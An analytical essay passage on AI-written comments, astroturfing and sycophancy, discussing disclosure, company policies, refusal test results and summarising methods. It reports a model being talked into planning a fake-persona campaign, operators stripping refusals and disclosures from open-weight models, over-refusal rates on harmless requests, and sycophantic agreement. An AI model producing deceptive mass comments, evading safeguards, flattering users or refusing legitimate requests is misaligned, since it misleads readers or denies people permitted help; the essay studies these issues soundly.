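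A bot can stay useful when it is labelled as AI, since the label made no significant difference for the bot that widened the range of arguments. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure might not make a compliment less persuasive either. Disclosure mainly corrects readers' impression of how many people are behind the comments.

An operator can delete the model's disclosure before posting the comment, and readers may then trust unmarked comments too much, as they may with platform labels. Disclosure would work best where the forum or the company running the agent controls the posting software and can attach the disclosure outside the comment's text.

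### Many voices for one operator

When someone asks a model for fifty comments from fifty invented residents, the purpose is clear from the prompt. The model could decline to write comments that the user will pass off as coming from unconnected people, but still help the user argue openly. It could offer one open letter for supporters to sign, a list of talking points, or a template labeled as one. Readers could then count how many people signed and see that they share one argument.

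OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* sets fairly similar limits on campaigns about candidates, parties and ballot measures. Users may get help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver, but they may not generate campaign posts or comments at scale. They also may not generate messages tailored to different audiences, even if a person reviews each one before sending it. The policy also bans fake endorsements, voter letters and comments, along with other astroturfing. An app that turns one campaign directive into thousands of differently worded posts would break these rules, even though real supporters post them.

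The campaign rules don't cover a vote on a translation budget, where only the general bans on deceit, spam and impersonation would apply. Those bans fit the case of twelve invented members well, but fit less well when twelve real members each ask for one compliment, because the people involved may not be trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic's policy prohibits deceptive political campaigns and fake digital content meant to influence political discourse. The company is more permissive about open campaigning, since it treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its compliance tests.

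Some people have good reasons to ask a model for many invented voices. Novelists write crowd scenes, and researchers need artificial campaigns to test detectors, as Grimme did. A model can often infer the purpose from context or ask about it, but it will sometimes refuse people with legitimate reasons.

### Do models refuse such requests?

Anthropic published its latest election tests in April 2026. One test used 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Another used simulated multi-turn conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, including fake personas and deceptive amplification.

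| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 election requests, appropriate responses | 100% | 99.8% |
| Influence operations over several turns, appropriate responses | 94% | 90% |

The longer conversations are closer to what a determined operator would do. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting an inappropriate response, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of getting at least one. At 10% per attempt, the chance would be 65%. Failures may not be independent, and a single lapse may be of little use to the operator, but a score of 94% is weaker protection against repeated attempts than it appears.

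Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the tests, which took place on simulated social media with moderation and other obstacles and included an astroturfing campaign to discourage voting. With safeguards and training in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

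Outside the tests, the models' record is mixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so other operations were apparently already under way. Stokel-Walker's *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (October 2026) describes getting an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to plan a campaign of fake personas and mass comments after a long conversation designed to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

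All of these cases involve elections or state propaganda, where the harm is obvious, so they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request for a dozen friendly comments under a forum proposal.

Stricter refusal would also affect honest users. A residents' group that asks for several versions of its own appeal could easily look like an astroturfing operation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused at most 2.8% of prompts on an older test of harmless requests, but between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer test built from harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

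Half of Claude Opus 5's refusals in that study came from a separate filter that blocked the request before the model could respond. A filter that only blocks requests can't help advocates by asking who will sign the comments or suggesting an open letter instead.

### Summaries that don't count compliments

A model that summarises the translation thread could report the distinct arguments and where they came from, instead of reporting strong support from twelve members. It might write, "The replies give two reasons for the plan, accessibility and growth, and both come from the proposal. Nobody discusses the cost. The replies don't show how many members support the plan." An official or member who reads only the summary would then not rely on an inflated count.

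American agencies already have a legal reason to work this way, because they weigh comments by substance rather than by the number of copies. A summary would also need to identify any source the comments share and explain why the repetition adds little, since readers often fail to discount it themselves.

The number of people who hold a view matters in some decisions, and a summary that leaves it out can hide real support. If 400 residents each write that a bus route is essential to them, a summary that lists only "one argument for keeping the route" omits how many people say they rely on it. A model writing the summary could report how many commenters the organiser has verified, separately from the list of arguments, and mark groups of comments that share wording.

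Operators would also adapt. If officials look for distinct arguments, operators can use a model to produce twenty different arguments as easily as twenty copies of one. The summary shouldn't present a longer list of arguments as a stronger case, and it should separate claims with evidence from bare assertions. The summarizing model also has to group equivalent arguments, and if it does this carelessly, it could merge "it costs too much" with "the cost estimate is wrong", which call for different answers.

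### Training without needless contradiction

Developers could try to reduce sycophancy by changing the reward that produces it. The crudest way is to subtract a fixed penalty, $p$, from the score of every agreeing answer. In the idealised formula for tuning, with even odds at the start, the odds of agreeing become

$$e^{(r_A-r_B-p)/\beta}$$

With the earlier values, a score difference of 0.41 and $\beta = 0.1$, a model without the penalty agrees at odds of about 58 to 1. A penalty of $p = 0.41$ makes the odds even, and $p = 0.8$ makes them about 50 to 1 against agreeing. If raters favour agreement just as much when the user is right, a model trained with the larger penalty contradicts correct users as readily as mistaken ones. The small increase in discouraging and dismissive replies from Claude Sonnet 5 may be a mild version of this, although Anthropic's figures don't establish the cause.

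A more precise method is to train on pairs of requests that differ only in the user's stated opinion. Developers can add "I think the answer is yes" to one copy of a factual question and "I think the answer is no" to the other, then reward the model for giving the same correct answer to both. This removes the benefit of echoing the user without penalizing agreement itself.

A model that learned to ignore users' opinions everywhere would be a bad ghostwriter, because a comment posted under a member's name should reflect her opinion. Comments therefore need a more complicated approach, and the table outlines what a developer might reward.

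| What the user tells the model | Sound proposal | Proposal with a budget mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask for her view | Ask for her view and mention the mistake |
| "I support it" | Write her support | Mention the mistake, then write what she decides |
| "I oppose it" | Write her objection without inventing faults | Write her objection and mention the mistake |

A model that always praises the post would fail most of these cases, as would one that always finds fault. Sycophancy tests that check only whether the model agrees with its user would miss the first row.

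Guidance from the developer may have only a limited effect, as the marking guides did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for responses that reflect chosen values and traits, then reinforces Claude's political neutrality with instructions in every conversation on Anthropic's own site. OpenAI is testing new ways to teach its values and admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

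Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations support the same answer in each, so the examples don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A request for a warm reply to a weak proposal is one such case. Writing the reply would be faithful to the user's intent, but honesty towards everyone who will read it is a reason to ask what the user really thinks.

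### Would people use a less agreeable model?

People like agreement, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming replies more highly. In *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, Silberling (2026) describes GPT-4o as popular and as OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI first planned to retire the model in August 2025 but kept it available until February 2026.

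But these preferences concern how a chatbot treats its own user. Someone who asks for a comment to post also has a reputation to protect, because other members think less of people they suspect of using AI. A tool that asks one question and then writes a comment in their own voice might suit them better than one that writes a compliment everyone recognises as AI-written. False agreement also harms the thread's other readers, who didn't choose the tool.

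A harder objection is that people have a right to a ghostwriter. Politicians have speechwriters, and a company that decides which opinions deserve help would have too much power. OpenAI defends its own approach with a version of this argument, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The 2025 Spec prohibited models from refusing requests unless the rules required it, and from avoiding topics in ways that could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

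Most of the changes described here are compatible with a user's right to get help with her own opinion, since she still decides what to post. Only the refusal to invent unconnected commenters takes a choice away from her, and that right doesn't cover speaking as fifty other people.

### Copies a model cannot see

A model answering one member has no information about the eleven others who have pasted in the same proposal, but it can still use a better default. Thousands of people send it similar requests, so any habit in its replies works like a policy. If it adds praise whenever a user gives no opinion, it will do so for all twelve members. Asking each member what she thinks would instead make their comments depend on twelve people's answers.

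The developer can also see patterns that a single conversation doesn't show. In June 2026 OpenAI described a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon", in which a group of accounts generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. A single comment of this kind would look like an ordinary resident's complaint, and many residents do hold that view. Another group asked for criticism of American tariffs that mentioned President Trump but left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected that group to a network of probably inauthentic social media accounts.

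This kind of monitoring requires examining people's private conversations, and it may flag real campaigners. It also covers only the company's own customers, so twelve members spread across four companies' models would not stand out to any of those companies.

Operators can avoid refusals and monitoring by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, on their own computers. They can train the refusals away or remove the disclosure notice, and current open models can easily write ten-word compliments. Restrictions on commercial models therefore do little to stop skilled operators, though they may stop careless ones. Even a campaign that gets its comments written can fail to find readers. OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified from one covert operation against OpenAI got little or no visible engagement.

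The objection is much weaker for incidental agreement. A member who clicks on a suggested compliment isn't trying to evade anything, and she is unlikely to install an open-weight model because LinkedIn's assistant prompted her for an opinion. In the mixed thread, six of the ten empty replies came from people like her. Their comments depend on the default in the tool they already use, and the tool's developer can change that default.
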